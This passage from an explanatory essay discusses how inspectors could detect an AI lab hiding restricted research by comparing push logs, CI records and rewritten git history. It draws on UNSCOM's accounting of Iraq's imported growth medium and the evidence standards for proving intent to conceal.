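Chance alone could move the estimate by about seven in either direction, so the number of unseen pushes could easily be three or seventeen.

The result depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a push on one list is no more or less likely than any other push to be on the second. These two lists probably aren't independent, because CI usually starts when the code host sends it a message. A fault in the code host can therefore keep a push off both lists and make the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the lists cover different kinds of work. For example, if CI ignored many of the pushes that the log caught and the lists shared only 600, the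 formula would give 1,200. A better second list would come from a system that doesn't depend on the code host. One such list is the commit hashes that training machines reported to an experiment tracker, although it would cover only code that somebody used for training.

The method can't detect pushes that somebody deliberately kept off both lists. Suppose researchers made another 100 pushes that month to a separate server that neither list covers. The true total is now 1,060, but the lists haven't changed, so the formula still gives 960. An inspector can use the estimate only to judge roughly how many pushes were lost through ordinary faults.

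For most inspections, the 50 pushes that only the vendor recorded will matter more than the estimate. Each has a hash and a time, and inspectors can ask the lab why the push is missing from its own log.

### The growth medium that Iraq imported

UN inspectors used a comparison of this kind to investigate Iraq's biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. It set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify the declarations. Iraq said its biological work had been basic research by ten people. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed its information and tried to draw up a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it used, destroyed or still has.

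One of the materials was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts for diagnosis, but a factory needs a great deal of it to produce anthrax. UNSCOM (1995) gave these quantities in its April report:

| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Growth medium that Iraq imported in 1988 through one purchasing agency | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Declared use of such media by all of Iraq's hospitals | Under 200 kg a year |
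| Stock from that import still in Iraq, under UNSCOM's monitoring | About 22,000 kg |
| Unaccounted for | About 17,000 kg |

At the declared rate, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use the imported material, which the manufacturer guaranteed for only four or five years. Iraq had also bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospital laboratories normally buy packages of up to a kilogram because the material spoils quickly once opened.

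Iraq admitted the purchase and called it a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters destroyed the material and the paperwork after the war. UNSCOM noticed that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents, then conceded it had "recreated" them.

*The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, states that the evidence inspectors had collected by 1995 also included information from former suppliers about equipment and large quantities of growth medium. UNSCOM's April report doesn't attribute the 39,000 kg to suppliers, so it is unclear how much of the figure rested on sales records. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* describes the general method, in which inspectors asked suppliers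 what they had sold and to whom, then cross-checked the answers. UNSCOM's head kept the companies' names secret so that they would keep cooperating.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents. UNSCOM linked the admission to the import evidence in its final report, quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. Politics probably also played a part, since Iraq had said in May that it would address the biological question if it saw progress towards lifting the sanctions, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

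The admission was still incomplete. Iraq denied having put the agents into weapons, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that it had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing medium. In August a general who had been in charge of the weapons programmes left for Jordan, and Iraq then withdrew its declaration and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The material balance had indicated that Iraq produced the agents, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after an insider had left.

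### What carries over to code

Several parts of the method apply to a lab. When the totals disagreed, UNSCOM tested Iraq's explanation for the gap, down to which regions had seen riots. An inspector can do the same when a lab says that housekeeping deleted a commit. The inspector can also check whether the settings of training runs suit the purpose the lab gives for them, as UNSCOM did with the size of the drums.

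Claims of destruction need checking as well. Iraq declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 missiles of one type. The true number was 83, and UNSCOM reported that Iraq had inflated the count to hide its own production of missile engines. A lab's register of deleted commits could contain a similarly false entry, which is a reason to compare the register with backups and CI logs.

UNSCOM also learned not to balance one declaration against another. It explained in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) that it had to revise its early positive conclusions because it had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. It declined to present a material balance for biological weapons because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. Similarly, if a lab supplies both the repository and the push log, a perfect match shows only that the two agree.

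The comparison with growth medium fails in other respects. Medium is a physical quantity, so 39 tonnes minus 22 leaves 17 that must have gone somewhere. But nobody can say how many commits a lab should have, and one missing commit may contain a typo or a new training method. Computing time is a closer equivalent. If a cloud company billed a lab for 100,000 GPU hours in a month and the lab's recorded jobs used 70,000, the inspector can ask about the other 30,000, though idle machines may account for many of them. Scher's evidence on small clusters suggests that a forbidden experiment could be too small to show up in such a total.

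Iraq also had to buy its growth medium from a few foreign companies, whereas a lab can write and store code without any supplier. But code is much easier to identify, because an inspector can recognize a recovered commit by its hash. UNSCOM had no way to prove that a given drum was one of the missing ones.

### Three separate findings

An inspector needs separate evidence for each of three claims: that someone rewrote the history, that the removed commits contained restricted research, and that the lab intended to conceal that research.

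| Finding | Evidence it needs | Innocent alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrote the history | A push record or older copy in which the branch's old tip isn't an ancestor of the new one | The inspector received an incomplete copy |
| The removed commits contained restricted research | The commits, or a package, saved patch or run settings detailed enough for an expert to assess | Permitted work with similar names or tools |
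| The lab intended to conceal it | Evidence of what people knew and wanted when they removed the commits | Tidying up, a leaked password or automatic deletion |

The first is usually the easiest. The push record for mchen's force push and a copy of both histories are enough, and an outside CI log that contains the hash d05e makes the record harder to dispute.

For the second, a hash is never enough, and even the full commit may not be. An expert has to compare the commit with the agreement's definition of restricted research, and the date matters because the work may have been legal at the time. The commit shows that somebody wrote a training script, but the inspector needs a record of an experiment run, a build log or a bill for the machines to show that they ran it.

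The third is the hardest, and people are tempted to assume it when records are missing. UN inspectors faced this pressure again in 2003, when some governments were convinced that Iraq still had banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that a document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for (*Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). He warned against concluding that the agent existed, but said it remained possible. By June, his inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes or of significant quantities of banned items, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

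The two cases began with similar gaps, but in 1995 UNSCOM also had evidence of the wrong packaging, an explanation that didn't fit the map, and documents that Iraq admitted it had recreated. Even then, it reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials for weapons agents. Direct evidence of intent came later. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to remove the evidence of its programme and keep the equipment.

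Timing is the clue an inspector is most likely to overrate. Suppose a lab has 40 repositories, and in an average week 5% of them have a force push to main. In the week after the lab receives notice of an inspection, routine work alone would be expected to produce such pushes in two repositories, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. Blix made a similar point about satellite images that the United States had presented as signs of a clean-up at a munitions depot. He noted that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

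Evidence of concealment is stronger when routine work would be unlikely to produce it. If someone removed one project's commits from the repository, deleted its CI logs and then deleted its experiment runs, they took three separate actions in three systems. A leaked password might explain removing the commits and logs, but probably not the experiment runs. A false answer to the inspector's question is also evidence of concealment, and so are messages about what the inspector will see. It also matters who hid the work, because a researcher may have hidden an experiment from their own managers, in which case the lab broke the rules without intending to deceive anyone.

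An agreement could borrow a standard from American civil courts. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the court can still order milder measures to make up for the harm.

An agreement could also make the loss of a required record a breach in itself, with a modest penalty, so that in many cases the inspector would not have to prove intent. UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq divided duties in a similar way. In 1998 Iraq argued that the inspectors had to either prove it still had banned items or clear it. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had the duty to disclose and the inspectors the duty to verify, because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. Under this division, a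 lab would have to account for the five unexplained commits, and the inspector would have to prove concealment only to seek the heavier penalty for it.
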